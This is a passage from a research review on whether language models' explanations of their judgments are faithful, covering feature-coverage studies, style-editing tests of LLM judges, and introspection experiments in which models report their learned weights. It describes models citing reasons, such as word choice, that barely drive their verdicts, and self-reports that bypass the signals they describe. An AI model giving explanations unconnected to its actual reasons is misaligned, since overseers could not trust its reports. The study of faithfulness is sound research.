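Patil did compare explanations with predictive features, although the features were particular words and not grammatical constructions. DeepSeek-R1 labelled and explained 25,000 film reviews (positive or negative), 7,458 news items (four topics) and 70,000 short descriptions (15 categories). For each text, the simple classifier listed up to five words or two-word phrases that counted most strongly for a label, and up to five that counted most strongly against it. Patil then calculated what share of each list the explanation mentioned:

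coverage = (1 / |*T*|) × Σ *m*(*f*, *e*)

*T* is the list of words and |*T*| is its length. The function *m*(*f*, *e*) is 1 if explanation *e* mentions word *f*, and 0 otherwise. If the list for a bad review is *dull*, *waste*, *worst*, *boring* and *mess*, an explanation that mentions only *dull* and *boring* has a coverage of 2/5.

| Texts | Supporting words, label right | Supporting words, label wrong | Contradicting words, label right | Contradicting words, label wrong |
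|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| News items | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| Film reviews | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned about half of the supporting words for the descriptions and news items, but little more than a quarter for the reviews. Patil suggests this is because opinions about films depend on a wider range of words. The pattern held when the classifier listed three or seven words, and with a second type of classifier.

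The asymmetry that Patil reports in how explanations use evidence for right and wrong labels may come from how the words were counted. According to the description of the experiments, a word counts as supporting or contradicting the classifier's label, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose the classifier correctly calls a review positive, and DeepSeek-R1 calls it negative because the reviewer found the first hour dull. *Dull* counts against "positive", so the explanation is recorded as citing a contradicting word, even though the word supports DeepSeek-R1's verdict. The figures could therefore mean only that explanations cite words that support the verdicts they accompany, which unfaithful explanations would do just as well as faithful ones.

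When Patil removed supporting words from the news items, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy barely changed, partly because the changes to its labels cancelled out. About 7.3 percent of the labels differed from those it gave after random deletions, with 276 going from right to wrong and 230 from wrong to right. Removing contradicting words raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, correcting 270 labels and making 98 wrong.

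So at least some of the listed words influence DeepSeek-R1. The test doesn't show that its explanations identify the influential ones, because Patil removed words whether or not an explanation had mentioned them. A more direct test of the explanations would have compared the effect of removing words an explanation mentions with the effect of removing equally predictive words it leaves out.

The classifier's list can't be treated as a list of DeepSeek-R1's own reasons, because DeepSeek-R1 may reach the same answer in a different way. The classifier also uses only words and pairs of words. If DeepSeek-R1 labelled a review negative because the praise in it was sarcastic, and its explanation mentioned the sarcasm, the explanation could be entirely faithful and still have a coverage of zero.

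One remedy would be to train the classifier on DeepSeek-R1's own labels instead of the correct ones, which would be a form of policy capturing. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 96.5 percent of the film reviews correctly, though, so a classifier trained on its labels would be almost identical to one trained on the correct labels. The method suits stylistic judgments better, because a model's ratings of formality can differ a good deal from other people's, which makes it easier to identify the features that predict that model's ratings in particular.

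### Comparing a model's reasons with a person's

In essay scoring, a human rater's reasons are another possible benchmark for a model's explanations. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared the reasons that seven models and a certified rater gave for their scores on 30 emails written in Chinese by American students. They converted each set of reasons into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the models' lists were to the rater's. They didn't measure any features of the emails.

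For six of the seven models, the model's reasons and the rater's were more similar on average when their scores differed by one point than when they matched, although for one of the six this rests on a single email. Their discussion states the opposite, that the reasons were consistently more similar when the scores matched. GPT-4o's scores were closest to the rater's, but when the two agreed, their reasons had an average similarity of only 0.45, compared with 0.60 for OpenAI's o1, whose scores agreed less with the rater's.

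With so few emails, these differences may be due to chance. The way Hua and colleagues prepared the explanations is a bigger problem. They deleted all non-English characters, including any Chinese words quoted from the emails, which are the easiest part of an explanation to check. They also removed common words using a standard list that includes *not*, so "the vocabulary is not varied" and "the vocabulary is varied" would have become the same text. The similarity scores probably depend more on which topics the explanations cover than on their claims about those topics. Even perfect agreement with a trained rater would be evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

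### Same description, different winner

*JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026, shows why an accurate list of features may not be enough to explain a verdict. The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses to the same request. They asked 21 models which response was better overall and, in separate prompts, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, formality and factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and kept an answer only if it stayed the same.

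To estimate a judge's priorities, they coded each attribute *d* as +1 if the judge found more of it in response A, −1 if it found more in response B, and 0 if it gave no stable answer. They then fitted:

probability of preferring A = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *b* allows for a general leaning towards one response. Each *w* is an estimated weight. For the 19 judges in the main analysis, the equations correctly predicted an average of 82 percent of the verdicts that weren't used to fit them.

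The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. When the researchers estimated a judge's weights from two halves of the data, the reliability was at least 0.91. Between judges, the weights correlated at 0.61 on average. In a simulation where all the judges had the same priorities, estimation error alone lowered the average correlation only to 0.94, so it can't explain an average as low as 0.61.

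The researchers also looked for cases in which two judges both gave stable answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5 percent of these cases, compared with 21.8 percent when they disagreed about at least one attribute. Among cases with at least 40 such attributes, they chose different winners 7.5 percent of the time.

Different priorities are only one possible reason for the 14.5 percent. The judges recorded which response was more detailed, for example, but the analysis ignored how much more detailed it was. The judges also gave each overall verdict only once, with the responses in a single order, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency that a second attempt would have revealed. The fitted weights are better evidence that the judges' priorities differ.

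Two judges could therefore both write, truthfully, that response A is more detailed and response B more concise, and then choose different winners. Their description would match the texts, but it wouldn't explain either choice unless it also indicated how much each judge values detail and concision. If a judge wrote "I preferred A because it is more detailed, and I care more about detail than brevity", a researcher could compare that claim with the weights. *JudgeProfile* doesn't test such claims because it doesn't collect the judges' reasons.

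The judges agreed especially well on some attributes that are close to things one can count, which is encouraging for register analysis. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more verbose in 96 percent of comparisons and on which had more complex language in 95 percent. They agreed on factual accuracy in only 64 percent. Agreement on readability, also a stylistic attribute, was only 71 percent, so a complaint that a text is hard to read may mean different things from different models.

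*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of LLM judges, found that style played a much larger role. The judges, which were models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared responses overall and on five criteria. Across the models that wrote the responses, overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with style scores, 0.88 with correctness scores and 0.11 with conciseness scores. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini as the judge, rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone reduced their overall score by 96 percent, while changing one important fact in each reduced it by 13 percent.

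The correlation of 0.999 is limited evidence because each judge supplied both scores. A judge's overall preference may have influenced its judgment of style, much as disliking a teacher made students find the teacher's accent irritating. A correlation that high suggests that the judges took "style" to mean little more than "good". The sarcasm test is stronger evidence, although it compares an extreme change of tone with a single factual error.

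In *JudgeProfile*, the average weight for a correct final answer was almost four times that of a typical attribute, while verbosity and formality both had below-average weights. Feuer and colleagues correlated total scores for whole models, whereas *JudgeProfile* estimates the effect of each attribute while holding 86 others constant. These methods differ too much for the two studies to show that judges have come to give more weight to substance since 2024.

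### Finding reasons that explanations leave out

Correlations are most useful for finding features that explanations fail to mention. Sentence length correlates with ChatGPT's scores for abstracts, which suggests that it influences them. A researcher would not discover this by reading its comments on a thousand abstracts if they discussed only rigour and originality. A researcher could list the features with the largest estimated weights, count how often the explanations cite each one, and look first at those with a large weight and few mentions. The pronouns on ChangeMyView would also be good candidates, since few people would think to say that a post changed their mind because it used the word *I* so often.

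Explanations can also cite features that don't predict the verdicts. Across eight models and more than 6,000 ChangeMyView replies, verdicts barely depended on definitive words in the reply. If the models' justifications often credited confident wording, that would be a reason to doubt those justifications, unless confidence helped some replies and hurt others.

Neither kind of mismatch proves that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose ChatGPT's comments praise a paper's rigour and never mention its long sentences. The comments may omit a real influence, or the verdict may depend on rigour, and sentence length may predict it only because rigorous papers tend to have longer sentences. Adding experts' ratings of rigour to the regression would help distinguish the two, because the weight for sentence length should shrink if rigour is the real reason.

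A better comparison would hold the research constant. Many papers have two abstracts, one from a preprint and one from the journal. If ChatGPT regularly gave the higher score to the version with longer sentences, the quality of the study couldn't be the reason. But authors often revise an abstract's content as well as its wording, so this comparison would be less conclusive than rewriting the sentences without changing the content.

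## Changing the style of a text and observing the verdict

Edit tests leave much less uncertainty than correlations because researchers can change a text's style while keeping its topic and ideas the same. However, it is hard to change only the style.

### Praise for word choice that hardly affected the score

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, used this method to test a model's stated reasons. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, first rated 30 texts, five from each of six groups: literary fiction, magazine journalism, news, blogs, social media and anonymous forums. It guessed each text's group and scored its prose, depth, craft, voice, impact and overall quality out of 10. Moëll then read the roughly 36,700 characters of reasoning for a theory of good writing, and found one in which deliberate craft, depth and a distinctive voice matter more than correctness. Clear,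 competent news reports got 6 out of 10, while most of the literary passages got 9 or 10. In its reasoning about the best texts, the model also often praised their "precise vocabulary" and "word choice".

For the second study, Moëll took passages from five famous novels, by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. Each passage had six rewritten versions, five weakening one quality each and a sixth weakening all five. DeepSeek R1 rated every version in five separate runs, and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family, rated each version once.

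| Quality weakened | Edit | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | common synonyms replace sophisticated words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | sensory details and metaphors go | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | uniform short sentences replace varied ones | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | generic, neutral prose replaces the author's | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | sentences become simpler and more fragmented | 2.78 | 3.20 |
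| All five | all of the above | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Simplifying the vocabulary hurt the verdict least with both models. Moëll concludes that DeepSeek describes vocabulary as important but reacts little when it changes, and suggests that the praise may be an example of unfaithful reasoning.

The effect of some edits varied widely between authors. Making the prose generic lowered scores by 2.34 points on average, but by 5.7 for Woolf and only 0.4 for Orwell. The structure edit lowered Fitzgerald's score by 6.2 points and the rhythm edit lowered it by 5.4, while the rhythm edit lowered Morrison's by only 0.2. An explanation that credits a passage's distinctive voice could therefore be faithful for Woolf and mostly wrong for Orwell. The vocabulary and imagery edits did not lower any author's score much.

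In the first run, simpler vocabulary did not lower the score, and the combined edit lowered it slightly more than the separate edits did in total, but neither result held over five runs. QwQ's figures come from one run, in which it penalised the generic versions more than the versions that combined all five changes. Part of that difference may be due to a connection error that left Fitzgerald out of QwQ's average for voice.

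### How much the vocabulary result shows

Moëll describes the praise for word choice as frequent but doesn't count it. The theory of quality also comes from the 30 texts in the first study, and only three of the five rewritten passages were among them. To call the praise unfaithful, a researcher would need to change the words in a passage whose word choice DeepSeek had praised and see the score stay the same.

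The edit may not test what the praise was about. The vocabulary versions replace *spiteful* with *mean* and *vulnerable* with *sensitive*. These words are plainer, but a plain word can be precise. A better test of whether precision matters would be to replace some words with others that are equally difficult but fit less well.

The edits also differ greatly in size. In the published example, from the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, the vocabulary version changes two words and drops the clause "and so did the children". The voice version rewrites nearly everything. Simple counts show some further side effects (the word lengths leave out the house number 124):

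| Version | Words | Words per sentence | Letters per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Vocabulary | 15 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Voice | 21 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Combined | 15 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The vocabulary version is a quarter shorter than the original. The voice version has longer words than Morrison's, including *malevolent* and *presence*, and so does the combined version, which was supposed to have simpler vocabulary. The score fell by 0.41 points for a change of two words and by 2.34 for a complete rewrite, so the difference doesn't show that vocabulary affects DeepSeek's judgment less than voice does.

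Another problem is that DeepSeek named the author or the work in its reasoning for four of the five literary texts in the first study. Anyone who knows *Beloved* would still recognise it with two words changed, so its reputation could have kept the score high. Moëll replies that reputation can't be the whole explanation, because the combined edit lowered scores so much. But a heavy edit makes a passage harder to recognise, or turns it into an obviously bad copy. DeepSeek commented on a García Márquez rewrite that "the essential narrative magic survives even crude simplification", which suggests it knew the original and was judging the damage.

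Moëll also had DeepSeek rate new passages that imitated five literary authors. The imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3, but Moëll acknowledges that the imitations were probably worse writing. Using good but little-known texts would avoid this problem.

Five passages are too few to rank the larger effects. The published 95 percent interval for structure, 2.04 to 3.60, treats all 25 ratings as independent, although five ratings of one passage provide little information about other passages. Treating each passage as a single observation would widen the interval to at least 0.3 to 5.2. Removing the Fitzgerald passage lowers the average loss for structure from 2.8 to 1.9.

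The rhythm and structure edits also overlap, since both break up sentences. This may be why the five separate edits lowered the score by a total of 8.1 points, while the combined edit lowered it by only 5.6. Moëll attributes the difference to the scale's lower limit, but the combined versions scored between 2 and 5, so most could have fallen further.

The vocabulary edit had a small effect for all five authors and both models. This is a good reason to test DeepSeek's praise of word choice further, but it doesn't show that the praise was unfaithful.

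### Measuring the edit

Counting register features before and after an edit shows how much the edit changed the intended feature and what else it changed. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, did something close to this. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the errors in 1,100 essays that learners of English had written for the TOEFL, then produced one version with more complex vocabulary and sentences and one with simpler ones. Wang and colleagues measured the changes with seven features, four of which appear below, and had several models score the essays from 1 to 5. The feature changes are in standard deviations.

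| | More complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the words | +5.28 | −0.91 |
| Variety of the vocabulary | +2.99 | −0.61 |
| Words per sentence | +0.45 | −1.71 |
| Number of words | +0.08 | −1.06 |
| Change in GPT-4 Turbo's score | +0.66 points | −0.24 points |

The edit to make the essay more complex mainly made its words rarer, while the edit to simplify it mainly shortened the sentences and the essay. The two edits therefore weren't opposites, which complicates the impression from the scores alone that GPT-4 Turbo rewards complexity more than it penalises simplicity.

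A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the score depends only on the rarity of the words, with weight *v*, and on sentence length, with weight *s*:

5.28*v* + 0.45*s* = 0.66

−0.91*v* − 1.71*s* = −0.24

The solution is *v* ≈ 0.12 and *s* ≈ 0.08. A change of one standard deviation in either feature would then have a fairly similar effect, and the complex version would have gained more mostly because its words changed so much. The calculation ignores the other features, and GPT-4 Turbo may also have favoured its own prose. Still, the same adjustment could reverse the order of Moëll's effects, and it requires measuring the edits.

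In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) had GPT-5 mini rewrite 545 short test answers at six reading levels. A scoring system built on GPT-5-series models then graded the answers for skills such as collaboration, and was supposed to ignore the quality of the writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 2.89 for the versions that were easiest to read, 3.11 for the originals and 3.22 for the hardest versions. Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, conclude that sentence structure and vocabulary hardly affect the system's scores.

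Their figures support a narrower conclusion. The hardest versions had slightly shorter sentences than the originals (20.9 words against 21.7) but more syllables per word (1.8 against 1.5), so their higher reading level came entirely from longer words. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when sentences are longer than the students' own. The easiest versions were also 22 percent shorter than the originals, which may explain some of their small loss.

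Measuring only the intended feature isn't enough, because an edit can change others too. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) used a Llama model to damage one aspect of an essay at a time while keeping the rest constant. In one example, the version with spelling and punctuation errors also loses the capital letters at the start of sentences. The paper points out this side effect, which a count of misspelled words would have missed.

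The committee minutes show how a control edit can help. An active version might read:

> The committee approved the implementation of the revised procedure in March. Members noted objections to the allocation of funds and deferred further consideration.

The active version removes all three passives and keeps all four nominalisations, but it also shortens the text from 26 words to 23. Deleting *by the committee* from the original produces a control that also has 23 words but keeps the three passives. If a model rates the active version as less formal than this control, length can't be the reason. But the active version also names the people who acted, so a second control might keep the passives and add *by members*.

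When a language model rewrites a text, its own tendencies can affect the result. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. It found that imperfect rewrites can seriously bias the estimated effect of an attribute, and its solution is to rewrite twice. For example, a model makes the minutes informal and then makes that version formal again, and the researcher compares the two rewrites. The model produced both, so its general tendencies should largely cancel out.

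### Same idea, different presentation

A much larger edit test concerns judgments that style isn't supposed to affect. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from scientific papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions change only the presentation, for example to be longer, grander or more confident. Others remove the supporting detail, introduce a logical flaw or add useful information. Six models rated the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, with and without related literature to consult.

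The results use three measures, called SciStyleMetrics:

- **Style Bias Index:** how much the score changes when only the style changes. Lower is better.
- **Substance Recognition Rate:** how often the judge gives the better idea a higher score, for example when it compares a plain version with a flawed one.
- **Adversarial Win Rate:** how often a strong idea in plain language beats a weak idea in persuasive language.

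Ji and colleagues define the first measure as the average of:

|(styled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|

The plain score cancels out, leaving the absolute difference between the scores of the styled version and an ordinary paraphrase. The index therefore doesn't show whether a style raises or lowers scores. It also counts random variation as bias. If each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the index would be about 0.56 even if style had no effect.

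The four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566 for style bias, 0.504 for recognising substance and 0.554 for choosing substance over style. Ji and colleagues conclude that the judges are sensitive to style and poor at telling good ideas from bad ones. But the averages depend heavily on one small, older model, Llama-3.1-8B, without which they would be 0.43, 0.62 and 0.70. The last two measures also count ties as failures, so a judge can score near 50 percent without preferring the worse idea half the time.

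The three measures have to be read together. A judge called OpenReviewer had a style bias of only 0.078 when it received literature from the idea's general field, but it never scored the better idea higher, evidently because it gave nearly everything the same score. Asking the judges to allow for style made little difference overall. A trained add-on that identifies the style of each text and warns the judge about it reduced the bias only to 0.501, but raised the other two measures to 0.759 and 0.899.

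Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.185 points on average. A padded version of an idea may really be less clear, so this change isn't necessarily bias. Leaving clarity out would lower the overall index to about 0.41.

People who checked a sample of the rewrites found that about 93 percent kept the scientific substance, but the figure was 87.5 percent for the version that combined grand vision, novelty and practical value. Ji and colleagues relied on human and model judgments for these checks. Counting hedges, intensifiers and words per sentence would have shown how strong each style was, and whether the confident version had also become longer.

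### Hedges can be style or content

The confident versions raise a harder problem, because removing *may* from a scientific claim changes the claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore treat hedges as content in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Their verdicts should have stayed the same when an edit changed only the wording, such as the register or the order of clauses, and changed when an edit made the claim broader or more certain. Human annotators decided which edits altered the claim.

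After being adjusted to be about equally stable, the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5 percent of the wording edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits to the claim. They were better at detecting that a claim covered more cases than that it had become more certain. A judge whose verdict is unaffected by style may therefore also miss changes that should affect it.

Hedges do affect some judges' scores. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, tended to give lower scores to answers with phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty, especially uncertainty. Those judges were older and were assessing whether answers were correct, so the two results don't conflict, but they suggest that a claim such as "hedging lowers the score" needs testing separately for each kind of judgment.

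Chen and colleagues point out that whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the question. Making a claim more formal shouldn't affect whether the evidence supports it, but it should affect a judgment of tone. A test of formality ratings would therefore need to check that the rating changes when the register is edited and stays the same when the topic is edited.

### Informal answers and polished papers

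*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) tested formality more directly. The researchers wrote answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made versions that were informal, contained grammatical errors or sounded like a non-native speaker's. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the answers from 1 to 10, under explicit instructions not to penalise writing style or informal language.

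Informal essays lost 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. The style edits had little or no effect in mathematics and programming. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions can't prevent the bias, but they didn't run the test without the instructions, so the instructions may still have reduced the bias. They also didn't measure the edits, so an informal essay could have lost points for spelling or slang, or because its argument became less complete. Their example of informal language, from a mathematics answer, contains *u*, *gotta* and *boom*.

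This effect is much larger than the one Walsh and Ivan found, but both results could be right. Besides using models of a different age, Walsh and Ivan changed the reading level without making the answers slangy, and their system checks for particular skills before it calculates a score.

Newer models also react to style when nobody has told them to ignore it. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a language model polish scientific papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the reported results. In a simulation of peer review that used GPT-5.5, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had polished 40 percent of the paper. The increase is small, but it brings the average close to the 6 that a paper needs for acceptance in the simulation. Li and colleagues also measured the papers' language and found that several features had shifted at once towards those of machine-written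 papers. These measurements help describe the polishing, but they can't show which change raised the scores.

### Comparing explanations before and after an edit

Few edit tests record the model's explanations as well as its verdicts, and fewer analyse them. Jadhav and colleagues asked for a brief justification with every grade but report only the grades. If Llama graded the informal version of an essay two points lower and attributed the grade entirely to content, the lower grade would be strong evidence against that explanation, provided the edit had not changed the content.

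Wang and colleagues came closest to the full test. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to score essays and then explain each score with feedback on organisation, language and correctness. Three trained annotators, who did not see the essays, compared the feedback on 200 original essays with the feedback on edited versions and judged whether the edit was detectable.

| Edit | Edits detectable from the feedback |
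|---|---|
| More complex language | 100% |
| Words in the wrong order | 80% |
| Errors corrected | 72% |
| Spelling errors added | 68% |
| Subject-verb agreement errors added | 48% |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | 40% |
| Simpler language | 32% |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | 20% |

The simplified language and the shuffled sentences were hard to detect, and Wang and colleagues note that these changes also had relatively small effects on the scores. They suggest that the original essays were already simple and poorly organised, so the feedback contained much the same criticisms either way. The size of the edits may also matter, since the complex versions had far rarer words, which would be hard to overlook.

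Even the 100 percent figure doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. GPT-4 Turbo might mention sophisticated vocabulary because the essay contains it, whether or not it affected the score. A stricter test would change the vocabulary of each essay by the same measured amount, then compare the score changes for essays whose original feedback credited vocabulary with those for essays whose feedback didn't. If the feedback is faithful, scores should fall more in the first group. No 2025 or 2026 study of judges seems to have done this with measured register features.

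This edit test would be stronger evidence than any correlation between features and verdicts, and the strongest available without looking inside the model. Register features are most useful here for checking whether the intended feature changed, by how much, and what else changed with it. For qualities with no agreed count, such as voice and imagery, readers would still have to judge whether the edit made the intended change.

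## Comparing the weights a judge reports with known or estimated weights

In an edit test, researchers have to infer from a model's verdicts how much weight it gives a feature. They can also train a model to use particular weights and then ask it what they are.

### Teaching a model its weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models. They invented 100 characters' decisions, such as Macbeth choosing between two condos or Thor choosing between two refrigerators. The options in each decision always differed on the same five attributes. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and chose the option with the higher score:

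score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *w* is the weight on one attribute, and each *x* is the option's value for that attribute, rescaled to a common range. If Macbeth's weights were +60 for ceiling height and −90 for floor area, he would tend to choose small condos with high ceilings.

The experiment then had three steps:

1. Train each model further on 50 choices by each character. These 5,000 examples contain the options and the choices, but never the weights.
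2. Have the model make 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate session. Estimate the weights it now uses with a regression.
3. In ten more sessions per character, show the model two options and ask it to report only how heavily it weights each attribute. Average the ten reports.

Because the weights are random, a model can't report them accurately by using common sense about what people want in a condo. It also can't infer them from its own choices, because those aren't shown to it when it writes its reports. As a check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, without the extra training, to report their weights for the same decisions. These answers serve as the common-sense guesses that Nisbett and Wilson wanted researchers to collect.

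They then tried to improve the reports by training the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and testing them on the other 50, and repeated this with the groups swapped. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had never taught, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about what each character would want.

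| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The original model's reports and the trained model's weights in use | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights in use, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The same for untaught preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
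| The same for untaught preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 is far better than the common-sense guess, but it is too low to rely on any single reason. If the weights are roughly normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weight has the correct sign about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. At 0.74, the sign is correct about three quarters of the time. Random error in the estimated weights explains only part of the gap between 0.54 and a perfect correlation. The estimates correlated at 0.84 with the intended weights, so correcting for that error would raise 0.54 to at most about 0.64 (0.54/0.84).

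The result for untaught preferences is harder to interpret, because common sense could produce both the choices and the reports. A model can infer that Jean Valjean would want a cheap cereal, choose the cheap one, and report that price matters, without any access to how it chose. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. Asked how heavily it weights price, a model might answer +80 to mean "a lot", although its preference for low prices calls for a negative number. Learning to use the minus sign would raise the correlation without improving the model's access to how it chooses. Comparing these reports with guesses from another model trained to use the same scale would help rule out both explanations.

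### Accurate choices without accurate reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment with open Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All of them learned to choose well, and the weights they used correlated at about 0.9 with the intended ones, but only the largest began to report its new weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

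Even in the largest model, accurate reports came much later than accurate choices. At one point in training, the weights it used correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those it used. After three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore learn to judge by certain features well before it can report them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) likewise describes the ability to report learned behaviour as unreliable in models that haven't been trained to report it.

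It is also unclear whether an accurate report shows introspection. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices may have disposed the models to report the right weights without examining their own processes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the experiment has strong controls against guessing, but set a higher standard for introspection, which requires a model to represent its own internal states as such.

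For explanations of style, that standard matters less than whether the stated weights are right. A model with stored information about its tendency to reward passives could explain its ratings faithfully in general, but might still be wrong about a particular letter if it departed from that tendency.

Training can make a model's reports more accurate without making them depend on the signals they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report internal signals, such as how active a particular artificial neuron was. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when they replaced the signal with a different value, the reports often failed to reflect the change, especially for signals late in the network, so the models had evidently learned to predict the signal from other information. Including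 such replacements in the training largely fixed the problem.

A model trained to explain its formality ratings could take the same shortcut and learn what formality judges usually care about. To check for this, a researcher could change the model's weights by training it further on choices alone, then see whether its reports change to match.

### What a stylistic version would need

None of these choices concerned style. The options were also short lists of labelled numbers, such as a hotel's noise level in decibels, so the models didn't have to detect the attributes before weighting them, as they would with passives in a text.

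A stylistic version could replace the characters with imaginary editors who choose between two versions of a passage. Each editor would have random weights for features such as passives, nominalisations, contractions and sentence length. Some weights would have to contradict the textbooks; for example, one editor might prefer legal prose with many contractions. A tagger would count the features, and the weighted counts would determine which version the editor chose. The researcher would train a model on the choices and ask it to report each editor's weights, including those for a few features that the editor ignores.

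The model should also identify, in separate sessions, which version has more passives. If it can't, its choices won't follow the intended weights, however well it understands the editor. The passages need to be long enough that one extra passive doesn't decide the choice, and the two versions should have the same content.

Register features would be harder to vary independently. Suppose an editor rewards only passives, but the passages with many passives also have many nominalisations. The model might learn to prefer an official tone, and so give weight to both features. If it then reported that nominalisations matter, it would be describing its own weights correctly but not the editor's. Researchers should therefore compare reports with the weights the model has learned, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

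Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) show in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* that it is feasible to construct texts with nearly independent features. They built 18 properties, such as years of experience and school prestige, into 200 cover letters for a software security job. The properties were nearly uncorrelated with one another and had limited correlations with length. Only one, the fluency of the prose, concerned style, and it served as an irrelevant control. Register features would be harder to separate, because rewriting a passive often changes the sentence length too.

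Arnaudo and colleagues' statistical method could also separate a model's habit of mentioning a property from its response to the texts. A language model compared pairs of letters and described how they differed. For each property, the researchers then estimated how readily the model mentions it even when two letters hardly differ. For passives, this estimate would be high if the model mentioned them in every explanation.

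### A judge built from measured features

Another way to know what a judge relies on is to build it from the measurements. Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, did this in part for a program that decides whether two texts have the same author. It uses Gram2vec, which also supplies the grammatical frequencies in IXAM. Gram2vec turns each text into a list of more than 600 frequencies, including passives, function words and pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. The program standardises the frequencies and calculates the cosine similarity *s* between the two lists. A neural network then predicts a correction *r*:

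final score = *s* + *r*

If the final score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 in the worked examples, the program attributes both texts to one author.

The feature part is faithful by construction because the explanation can simply be the calculation. If *a* and *b* are the two lists, then:

*s* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The terms |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. In one example, two pieces of fan fiction by the same author have z-scores of 2.7 and 4.6 for passives, which adds 2.7 × 4.6 = 12.4 to the top of the fraction. A separate feature for the subjects of passives adds another 8.4, so the program largely counts the same habit twice. We can tell from the calculation itself that passives affected *s*, without needing an explanation from the program.

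This explanation can be faithful to the calculation and still be wrong about the text. If Gram2vec miscounts the passives, the score uses the wrong count, and an explanation that quotes it still describes the calculation correctly. One of the passives in the example is *it was connected*, but *connected* could also be read as an adjective describing a state, like *tired* in *it was tired*.

The features alone aren't very accurate. The table shows results with LUAR, a neural network designed for comparing authors. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random pair of texts by the same author gets a higher score than a random pair by different authors, so guessing gives 0.5.

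| Texts | Gram2vec alone | LUAR alone | Gram2vec with a LUAR-based correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Comments in Russian | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

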